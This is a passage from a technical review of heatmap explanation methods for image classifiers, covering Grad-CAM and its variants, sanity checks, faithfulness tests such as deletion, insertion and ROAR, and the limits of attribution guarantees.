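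How much this matters depends on how the network ends. ResNet and GoogLeNet average their last maps, so the gradient is the same at every position in a given map, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical heatmaps at that layer after rescaling. In VGG-16, three fully connected layers follow the last maps, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can disagree. Draelos and Carin's proof covers neither method in that case, and they recommend HiResCAM only for networks that end in one fully connected layer.

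Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) demonstrated the problem with a trained network in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They modified VGG-16 so that its first fully connected layer gave zero weight to the bottom nine of the 14 rows in each of the final feature maps. The bottom 54 pixel rows of a photograph, 24% of its area, then had no effect on any class score. The network still had a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%. On images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden part, Grad-CAM and most of its variants also highlighted some of the hidden part. This happens because a feature map that responds to dogs gets its weight from the visible rows, but step 4 applies that weight to the whole map, including the response to a dog in the hidden rows.

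The experiment also shows that HiResCAM's guarantee covers only the entries of the feature maps, not the pixels beneath them. The five remaining rows of the feature maps lie over the top 80 pixel rows of the photograph, but they can depend on the top 170 because their receptive fields are large.

People tend to prefer Grad-CAM's heatmaps to HiResCAM's, although Grad-CAM's are less exact. Draelos and Carin showed 42 crowd workers heatmaps from both methods side by side for 250 photograph-class pairs, using a 34-layer ResNet without the averaging step. For most classes, workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's highlights also overlapped more with hand-drawn outlines, with a mean IoU of 31.8% compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM.

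Draelos and Carin argue that an explanation's correctness should not be judged by how much it overlaps with the object. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a correct heatmap highlights the tracks and therefore scores badly on overlap with the train. Grad-CAM's broader maps can still be the better choice for outlining objects.

### Grad-CAM++ and small objects

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) reported that when a photograph contains several objects of one class, Grad-CAM often highlights only some of them. It may also cover only part of a single object. In their example, there are three objects of different sizes, and a separate feature map with 80 entries responds to each. The maps have a value of 1 at 15, 4 and 2 positions, and the gradient is 1 wherever the map is active and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the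 largest object appears 7.5 times as bright as the smallest.

Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ aₖ(i, j) · ReLU(∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j))

If a is 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2 at the active positions of the three maps, every map gets a weight of 1 and all three objects are equally bright. For real networks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues derived a general formula for a. After cancelling common factors, it is

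aₖ(i, j) = 1/(2 + gT),

where g is the gradient at that position and T is the sum of all the entries in the map.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiplied each photograph by its heatmap, which darkens the unmarked parts, and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as 50%. On ImageNet, the average fall was 36.8% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% with Grad-CAM. They also asked 13 people without knowledge of deep learning which heatmap best described the object in each of 250 photographs. Grad-CAM++ received 44% of the votes and Grad-CAM 22%, and the rest went to "same". This question favours heatmaps with wide coverage, though the researchers present it as a test of trust.

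In *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) question the derivation of Grad-CAM++. The derivation treats the coefficient a as a constant when differentiating with respect to the feature maps, although a depends on them. They compare this to solving ax = x² for a by differentiating both sides, which gives a = 2x instead of the correct a = x.

They also found that the formula has little effect in practice. On 10,000 photographs, gT in VGG-16 was usually small compared with 2, so a was close to ½ almost everywhere. Grad-CAM++ then gives nearly the same heatmap as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients left out. In a few cases the denominator comes close to zero and a becomes very large, which has no sensible interpretation.

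In the example with three objects, when the gradients are 1, the formula gives the maps weights of 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5, which are much more equal than Grad-CAM's. When the gradients are 0.001, the weights are again almost in the ratio 15 : 4 : 2, so the formula barely corrects for size. Leaving out negative gradients also makes the averaging problem worse. In the earlier 2×2 example, the mean of the positive gradients is 3/4 if the negative one counts as zero, so the top left gets +3 instead of +2, even though its local product is −4.

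### Score-CAM: weights without gradients

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) dropped the gradient in *Score-CAM*, partly because gradients can saturate and partly because a feature map with a high weight may not have a large effect on the class score. For one photograph, they kept only the region that each of three feature maps highlighted. The map with the highest Grad-CAM weight raised the class score least.

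Score-CAM measures the effect of each map directly:

1. Enlarge a feature map to the size of the photograph and rescale its values to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply the photograph by this mask, so that only the region where the map is active stays bright.
3. Run the masked photograph through the network and record how much higher the class score is than for a baseline image.
4. Repeat this for every map in the layer, and apply softmax to the results to get the weights.
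5. Add up the weighted maps and apply ReLU, as in Grad-CAM.

Score-CAM needs 512 extra forward passes for the 512 maps of VGG-16's last convolutional layer, while Grad-CAM needs only part of one backward pass. Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, keeping only the half of each photograph with the highest heatmap values. The probability of the class fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM, 45.5% with Grad-CAM++ and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. On 500 photographs with smaller objects, 63.7% of the Score-CAM heatmap's total brightness lay inside the object's bounding box, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM.

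The first of these tests somewhat favours Score-CAM because it masks the photograph and reads the network's output, as Score-CAM does to choose its weights. A partly darkened photograph is also unlike the images the network saw in training, so the score may change because of the darkening as well as the missing content.

Score-CAM keeps one weight per map, so it can't correct for maps that the network uses differently in different places. Softmax also makes every weight positive, so if the feature maps have already passed through ReLU, nothing in the sum is negative and the ReLU in step 5 has no effect. Grad-CAM removes the bottom right in the first 2×2 example, but Score-CAM could only make it fainter.

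### Use in 2026

None of these variants has replaced Grad-CAM. The pathology review says it is popular because it is convenient to use. It works with existing CNNs, adds little computation and produces a picture that a pathologist can inspect. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of programs that identify standard views in ultrasound scans, and Grad-CAM or a close relative appeared in 48 (62%). Researchers have also adapted it to Vision Transformers in different ways, and *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) audits the ambiguities this creates.

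*Med-CAM* (2026) cites a review of breast cancer detection in which SHAP, rather than Grad-CAM, was the most widely used method. SHAP averages each input's effect over different orderings of the inputs, like the Shapley–Shubik method.

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the CAM family of methods, concludes that their heatmaps are not interchangeable and that a study should report which output it explains, which method it used and how it evaluated the result. Studies often omit the evaluation. Only 22 of the 78 ultrasound studies measured whether their explanations were faithful to the network.

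## Do heatmaps depend on what the network has learned?

A heatmap can be faithful to a classifier only if it depends on the classifier's weights, which hold everything the network has learned. But a picture can look convincing without depending on them. For example, an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, can outline a bird in a photograph without using a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared such outlines with heatmaps for Inception v3 and found some of the heatmaps strikingly similar to the outlines.

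They therefore proposed two tests that destroy what a network has learned and check whether its heatmaps change. If someone shuffled the diagnoses in a collection of CT scans, trained a new network on them, and got the same heatmaps as before, those heatmaps couldn't explain how the original network connected a scan with a diagnosis.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test starts at the output and works back towards the pixels:

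1. Compute a heatmap for one photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
3. Randomise the next layer back as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare the heatmap from each stage with the original.

Adebayo and colleagues put Inception v3 through 17 such stages, using ImageNet photographs. They also randomised single layers and left the rest of the network intact.

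For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of those images. The network could only memorise the labels, so on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They ran this test only on small networks, a CNN and a fully connected network, with two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). They also used these networks in the weight test.

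Four measures scored how alike two heatmaps were. The first two were rank correlations, one of the signed values and one of the absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compared brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. The fourth compared the directions of the edges in the two maps. As a check on these measures, a gradient map compared with random noise scored almost exactly 0 on all four.

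| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and breaks into separate pieces |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes visibly, but still marks most of the digit as support |
| Integrated Gradients and gradient × input | The outline remains, but the signed ranking collapses | The signs change, but the outline remains |

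Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its detail from guided backpropagation, also failed the weight test. In another example, an Inception v4 network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided backpropagation map looked virtually the same with trained weights as with completely random ones.

Grad-CAM passed, but not on every measure. Its SSIM scores for Inception v3 were among the highest, along with those of guided backpropagation, so a researcher who used only SSIM might have rejected it.

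### Why the outline survives

For gradient × input, the photograph is one of the two factors, and randomising the weights changes only the other. Take eight pixels from an image of a digit, four black with the value 0 and four white with the value 1:

| | Four black pixels | White 1 | White 2 | White 3 | White 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0 each | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Random network | 0 each | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

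The rank correlation between the two maps is 0, so their rankings of how strongly each pixel supports the class are unrelated. But the rank correlation of their absolute values is 0.78, because both maps are blank at the same four pixels. A person can see the digit in either map. Integrated Gradients behaves similarly, since it multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the image and a baseline.

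Adebayo and colleagues also showed how an untrained convolutional layer can act as an edge detector. Suppose that a filter has the arbitrary weights 2, −3 and 2, and that the score is the sum of its responses after ReLU. The gradient along the middle of a longer row of pixels is then:

```
pixel value   0.1   0.1   0.1   0.1    1     1     1     1
gradient       1     1     1    -1     4    -1     1     1
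```

In the uniform parts of the row, every response is positive and each pixel gets a gradient of 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. At the step, one response is 2 × 0.1 − 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = −0.8. ReLU blocks it, which changes the gradients of the three pixels it was computed from. The edge is therefore visible in the map, although nobody trained the filter to find edges.

This small network adds up all its responses with equal weight. If the weights on the responses are random too, the plain gradient becomes noise, but guided backpropagation still roughly reproduces the photograph, as in the proof by Nie and colleagues. Their experiments confirmed that this effect depends heavily on small filters. In a random network without convolutions, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse copy than 64 convolutional filters.

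Nie and colleagues then replaced only some of the trained weights in VGG-16 with random ones. With trained convolutional layers, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. With random convolutional layers, the map reproduced the photograph in fine detail, including background that the trained layers had removed. Guided backpropagation therefore reflects which patches the convolutional layers have learned to let through, but very little of how the network then chooses a class.

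Their explanation is that the units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have similar incoming weights, at least in the two units they inspected. The signals sent back from these units therefore produce nearly the same map, and so does any sum of those maps with positive weights, whatever the class. In one experiment, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda made the network classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map hardly did.

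Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, proposed a fix for gradient × input. They compute a map for every class and keep a pixel only if the chosen class has the highest positive value there or the lowest negative one. In a random network with 1,000 classes, the chosen class's map would keep only one or two pixels in a thousand. The map did become almost blank when they randomised any one layer of VGG-19, so the method passed. A method can pass this way and still produce a poor map for the trained network, because the test checks only that the maps from the trained and randomised networks differ.

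### A similar heatmap can be the right one

An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct heatmap for the trained network highlights the digit, but a correct heatmap for a random network might too, since untrained filters also respond to edges. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images can therefore make a sound method fail the sanity check. They suspect that ImageNet causes the same problem, where a photograph often shows one centred object.

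They designed tasks in which a trained network should use a different part of the image than a network with random weights. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones. The guided backpropagation map for this network differed clearly from the map for a random network, even on a complete digit.

In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to recognise the added shape. They also paired small ImageNet photographs, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and the other from a group of five different classes that included baboons. The correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. An 18-layer ResNet trained on the pairs reached about 77% accuracy. For an espresso beside a baboon, both the plain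 gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. When the network had random weights, or had not yet been trained on the pairs, both methods highlighted both photographs.

Both methods therefore pass the weight test on these tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in the test to prefer the plain gradient. They show example pictures rather than similarity scores, and they did not repeat the label test. Their result doesn't contradict the analysis of VGG-16, because a network that never needs the baboon can learn to filter it out in its convolutional layers. Guided backpropagation would then show only the espresso for any class score. Comparing maps for different classes in the same trained network avoids this problem. Nie and colleagues extended their comparison from the tabby cat to 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and the maps again differed far more between classes with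 the plain gradient than with guided backpropagation.

### Noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a heatmap should change with the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much it changes. For two heatmaps A and B, the SSIM of each patch contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within the patch, σ_AB is the covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1, a covariance of 0.5 gives about 0.5, and a covariance of 0 gives almost 0. A method that returned fresh random noise for every network would therefore do extremely well on the test. The speckle in gradient maps lowers their similarity in the same way. Grad-CAM's broad, smooth patches may have had the opposite effect on its SSIM scores.

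Their other objection is that randomising from the output down leaves the early feature maps intact for most of the test, and strong activations in those maps probably still matter to the random layers above. Suppose one region has activations of 10 and another of the same size has activations of 1. With random weights, if the strong region's total contribution is positive, the weak region's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time. A correct heatmap would therefore still mark many of the same places. Parts of the photograph that the early layers don't respond to at all must also stay unimportant, whatever the layers above do.

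ResNet's shortcuts preserve even more of the signal when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a 34-layer ResNet, the shortcut carried most of the signal past the random weights, so the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A heatmap that changed completely would therefore have misrepresented how the network reached those scores.

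They noticed the problem because two kinds of test disagreed. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the class score back from layer to layer, do badly in tests that randomise the weights. But both did better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients at finding regions where blurring lowered the class probability. Several of them had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but the argument about noise follows from the formula, whichever method one prefers.

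### What a pass or a failure means

A heatmap that passes the weight test depends on the network's weights, but it may still mark the wrong evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy from July 2026, therefore describes both tests as necessary but not sufficient.

A method fails this test if it produces similar heatmaps for a trained network and a random one. The failure makes it unsuitable for finding faults in what the network has learned, but only if the two networks behave differently and the image contains something else that the heatmap could have marked. Otherwise, the similarity may be correct. Adebayo and colleagues allow that the heatmaps of a method that fails may still describe the network's architecture, which can be enough for some purposes.

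The result of the weight test can also depend on the sign of the values. Binder and colleagues cite a 2018 note in which Sundararajan and Taly showed that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs. Integrated Gradients heatmaps that show only absolute values fail the test.

Researchers still use the weight test but pay more attention to these limits. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it among current measures and describes a variant that averages the results over noisy copies of each image. The Quantus library can randomise layers from the top down, from the bottom up or one at a time, according to *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025). Binder and colleagues consider starting from the bottom potentially more informative because it removes the strong early activations immediately.

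*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites their criticism and uses the top-down test only as an additional diagnostic. With random weights in the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16, one variant of LRP produced maps that had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a clearer pass for a method that searches for a mask that selects the pixels the network needs. On 100 ImageNet photographs, masks for the trained network and for a completely random one had a correlation of 0.28, and the regions they selected had an IoU of only 0.04.

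The choice of similarity measure can reverse the conclusion. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a heatmap built into a Vision Transformer for medical images. After randomisation, the heatmap's cosine similarity to the original was 0.963, which suggests that it had hardly changed. But the most important 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and fairly even. For example, (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the three positions in opposite orders.

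### Shifting every pixel by the same amount

A heatmap can also change when the network's behaviour does not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a fully connected network on MNIST with black as 0 and white as 1. They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0. To compensate, they changed the biases of the first layer:

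b₂ = b₁ − w·m, where m is the shift.

The two networks have the same weights, activations, outputs and gradients. Suppose a pixel has a weight of 2 and the first network's bias is 0. A white pixel has the value 1 in the first network, which gives 2 × 1 + 0 = 2. In the second network, the same pixel has the value 0 and the bias is 2, which gives 2 × 0 + 2 = 2. But gradient × input assigns the white pixel 2 in the first network and 0 in the second, and assigns a black pixel 0 in the first and −2 in the second, so the importance moves from the digit to the background.

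The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave the same map for both networks. Integrated Gradients did too when the baseline was a black image, but not when it was an image of zeros, because zero stands for white in the second network and is therefore a different baseline there. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged.

Kindermans and colleagues then replaced the uniform shift with a pattern. They designed it so that the gradient × input heatmap would show a cat over one of the digits, and limited each pixel's shift to 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The second network again cancelled the shift and made the same predictions, but the heatmaps from gradient × input and from Integrated Gradients with either baseline showed the cat.

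Adding the pattern to the baseline too would remove the cat from the Integrated Gradients map, because (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′. This requires knowing which pattern was added, and someone who receives only the network and its prepared inputs may not know. A subtler pattern than a cat would be harder to notice.

### Changing the heatmap but not the answer

Smilkov and colleagues found that gradients can differ considerably between two images that look identical. Suppose a score is the larger of two pixel values, as in max-pooling. For pixels of 0.51 and 0.50, the gradient is (1, 0). If the first pixel falls to 0.49, the score drops only to 0.50, but the gradient becomes (0, 1), which moves all the importance to the second pixel.

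Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for such changes. They altered each pixel by at most 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, and took up to 300 small steps in the direction that changed the heatmap most. They kept only altered images for which the network gave the same answer. In a network with ReLU, the gradient is constant between the points where units switch on or off, so it gives the search no direction to follow. They therefore used a smooth approximation of ReLU for the search and tested the altered images on the original network.

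They ran the attack on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using SqueezeNet, a small CNN. One version of the attack lowered the heatmap values of the pixels that had been most important, and another moved the heatmap's centre as far as possible. A third concentrated the heatmap on a chosen region. In one photograph, it moved the highlight from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, though the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. Integrated Gradients was harder to attack than the plain gradient, but still vulnerable.

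Even without an attack, randomly adding 8 to or subtracting 8 from each pixel's value left, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels still in the top 1,000. The general shape of the heatmaps survived this noise much better, so a broad highlight is more trustworthy than the exact pixels within it.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the heatmaps to the network rather than to the heatmap method. The gradient correctly describes how the score responds to small changes at each of the two images, and that response differs between them. This defence is adequate if the heatmap is only meant to show the network's sensitivity at one exact image, but a doctor deciding where to take a biopsy needs an explanation that also holds for a second, almost identical scan.

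## Do heatmaps mark the evidence the network used, and do they help people?

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier used part of a photograph is to cover that part and run the classifier again. Zeiler and Fergus did this by moving a grey square across the image and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball visible, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball".

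### What occlusion measures

This method, called occlusion, needs no gradients, but it is slow. A square 32 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time has 25 positions along each side of a 224 × 224 pixel image, so one map takes 625 forward passes. Halving the step raises this to 2,401.

The map also depends on the size of the square. Suppose a network recognises a dog if at least one eye is visible. A small square hides only one eye at a time, so the probability never falls and the map is blank. A square that hides both eyes lowers the probability, but it also hides the nose between them, which may not matter.

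The colour of the square also affects the occlusion map. If a pixel has a value of 0.5 and a weight of 2, covering it with black (0) lowers the score by 1, white (1) raises it by 1, and mid-grey (0.5) leaves it unchanged. The map therefore shows the effect of replacing a region with one particular fill. The square's edges can also affect the network.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Covering parts of an image can also test heatmaps made by other methods. *RISE* (2018) proposed two such tests. The deletion test removes pixels in order of heatmap value, highest first, and records the class probability after each step. If the heatmap marks the evidence the network used, the probability falls quickly and the area under the probability curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good heatmap gives a large area.

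Suppose a photograph has four regions that contribute separately to the probability of "dog": 0.5 from the face, 0.3 from the ear, 0.1 from a ball and nothing from the grass. Heatmap A ranks them in that order, and heatmap B ranks them in reverse.

| Regions deleted | Probability, heatmap A | Probability, heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
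| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.24 | 0.66 |

For insertion, the areas are 0.66 for A and 0.24 for B, so A does better on both tests. The two tests can give conflicting results when the evidence is redundant. If either eye is enough for a probability of 0.9, a heatmap that ranks one eye first and the other last gets the best possible insertion area, 0.79, because inserting the first region raises the probability to 0.9. Its deletion area is also 0.79, the worst possible, because the probability stays at 0.9 until the second eye is removed.

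*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp heatmaps tend to do better on the deletion test and spread-out ones on the insertion test. It recommends deletion because the first steps stay close to the original photograph, whereas insertion starts from a black image. This argument is reasonable, but the paper also introduces a heatmap method that does best on deletion.

A sharper heatmap doesn't always score better on the deletion test. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on a small CNN that recognises 38 hand signs. They used 200 images and replaced the deleted pixels with pixels from a blurred copy of each image. They also multiplied each image by its heatmap and measured how far the class probability fell.

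| Ranking of pixels | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Average fall in probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% |

The Grad-CAM++ maps covered only the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little of the surroundings. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network uses evidence from the whole hand. The last column is biased towards broad maps, because they darken less of the image. The deletion test doesn't have this bias, since it removes the same number of pixels for both methods at every step. Grad-CAM still did better on it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on ImageNet with the masking measure, so neither method is more faithful for every network.

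Some recent methods search directly for the ranking of regions that gives the best curve. A greedy search over 64 regions tries all 64 as the first choice, then the remaining 63 as the second, and so on, which takes 2,080 forward passes in total. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduce the search by sampling many sets of regions of a fixed size. They keep the sets that give the highest class probability when everything else is masked, then sample the regions in those sets more often. They report better insertion and deletion results than earlier methods, including on a 101-layer ResNet. But the search maximises almost the same quantity that the insertion test measures, so a high insertion score is weak evidence that the ranking describes how the network handles the unmasked photograph.

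### The fill can change the verdict

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran the deletion test on a Vision Transformer that classified breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They removed patches in four ways: filling them with black, filling them with white, filling them with the darkest value in each scan (minimum intensity), and making the transformer ignore them (attention masking), which an ordinary CNN can't do. The black and white fills lay outside the range of brightness in the test scans. The table gives deletion areas for three of the heatmap methods they tested and for a random ranking. Gradient Attention Rollout is a transformer method that combines gradients with the weights by which patches exchange information.

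| Ranking of patches | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM was clearly better than a random ranking with attention masking but slightly worse with the black fill, where no method was clearly better than random. A researcher who used only black patches might have rejected it. The order of the top two methods also changes between columns, but their confidence intervals overlap every time, so the change means little. The classifier was right for only 57% of the test scans, and the methods might rank differently with a more accurate one.

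In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used ten heatmap methods, four network architectures and three datasets, and found similar trends whether they masked pixels with black, blur or noise. The choice of fill therefore doesn't always decide the result, but researchers who try only one fill can't tell whether it did.

Elisha and colleagues also object that the deletion test tracks the probability of only one class. Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.8 for "husky" and 0.1 for "shih-tzu". Deleting the whole dog lowers both to 0.05. Deleting only the muzzle lowers "husky" to 0.3 and raises "shih-tzu" to 0.5. A heatmap of the whole dog therefore scores better on the deletion test, although only the muzzle explains why the network chose one breed over the other. To score such explanations, they subtract the probability of the predicted class from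 that of the alternative after the deletion. This gives 0 for the whole dog and 0.2 for the muzzle.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A network may fail on a photograph full of grey holes simply because its training set contained nothing like it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs with the same kind of damage, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from missing information.

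Their test, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), avoids this problem:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test photograph.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of each photograph, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test set. The more it falls, the better the heatmaps found useful pixels.

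Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and tested 18 variants of heatmap methods on ImageNet, a food dataset and a bird dataset. Removing the pixels ranked highest by the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. These heatmaps also did no better than an edge filter that never used the network. SmoothGrad didn't help. Two related methods did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

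The poor results for the basic methods depend partly on how the test treats negative values. Squaring the values of a single heatmap, without adding noise or averaging, made the basic methods slightly better than random. Squaring changes the order of the values only if some are negative, so the improvement suggests that the original ranking had put large negative values near the bottom. The usual saliency map avoids this by showing absolute values. Still, slightly better than random is a weak result for a map meant to show the important pixels.

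Retraining also means that ROAR can give a correct heatmap a poor score. Suppose the original network recognises dogs by their leads, and the heatmap correctly marks the lead. After ROAR removes every lead, a new network can learn to recognise muzzles instead, so accuracy stays high and the heatmap scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different network from the one that produced the heatmaps. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative, but that accuracy can stay high even after informative pixels are removed if the remaining pixels contain redundant evidence.

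*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels to identify the object. If a heatmap exactly covers an aeroplane, removing those pixels leaves a grey hole in the shape of an aeroplane.

ROAR also tends to favour smooth heatmaps. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph often have nearly the same value, so removing every second pixel loses much less information than removing a solid block. In tests on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own, more detailed method. Smoothing the detailed maps removed the difference. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry maps, as does ROAD, a later test that doesn't retrain the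 network and fills the removed pixels in a way meant to give away less information. A good score for Grad-CAM on either test may therefore partly reflect its low resolution.

### The pointing game

Another group of tests compares the heatmap with the position of the object. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, in which a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point lies on an object of the chosen class. Accuracy is the share of hits, averaged over classes. The game needs no threshold and works for any kind of heatmap, but it tests only the brightest point.

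The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map:

score = (sum of heatmap values inside the object's box) / (sum of all heatmap values)

A heatmap with one value of 5 inside the box and ten values of 1 outside it scores a hit in the original game but only 5/15 = 33% in the energy-based one. Score-CAM's result, 63.7% of the brightness inside the box, was an energy-based score.

Neither version measures faithfulness, because neither runs the network on a changed image. In photographs with one large object in the middle, a program that always marked the centre would score well without using a network. And if a network recognises trains by their tracks, as in Draelos and Carin's example, a faithful heatmap scores badly because it marks the tracks instead of the train.

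The two kinds of test can be useful together. In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) wanted to replace occlusion in a system that detects prostate cancer in microscope images of tissue. The system uses a VGG-16 that examines each slide in small tiles. For a slide with 1,499 tiles, occlusion took about 27 minutes, compared with 1 minute for CAM, 2.2 minutes each for Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM, and 3 minutes for a version of LRP.

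Using ROAD to remove the 10% to 50% of pixels that each method ranked as most important lowered the network's performance more for CAM, Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM than for occlusion, and less for LRP. One possible reason occlusion did worse than the CAM methods, even though it measures the network's response directly, is that it covers one region at a time and so misses redundant evidence, while ROAD removes many regions together.

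Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM also placed the largest share of their brightness inside the areas that pathologists had outlined as cancer. Krebs and colleagues considered the outlines an imperfect standard, because they include some healthy tissue that a correct heatmap might leave dark. HiResCAM agreed best with the occlusion maps, which an earlier study had found to match the patterns pathologists look for. Krebs and colleagues chose HiResCAM, which cut the time to process all 87 slides from 3.3 days to 2 hours. The support for using it here is entirely empirical, because its mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to a network that takes the maximum of each final feature map.

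### What Integrated Gradients cannot guarantee

Integrated Gradients has a mathematical guarantee, called completeness, that its values add up to the change in the output from the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness does not make those values a reliable guide to how the output would change if the image changed.

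Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of functions that each take one input number, each input gets the value it would get from its own function alone.

Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a network has when one input changes by at most δ. For example, the output might rise or fall as the input increases. The user may apply any rule to the attribution values, including a random one. Let the specificity be the lowest probability, over all networks with the first behaviour, that the rule recognises it. Let the sensitivity be the same for the second behaviour. The theorem states that

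specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin without looking at the heatmap gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the heatmap can guarantee a better result.

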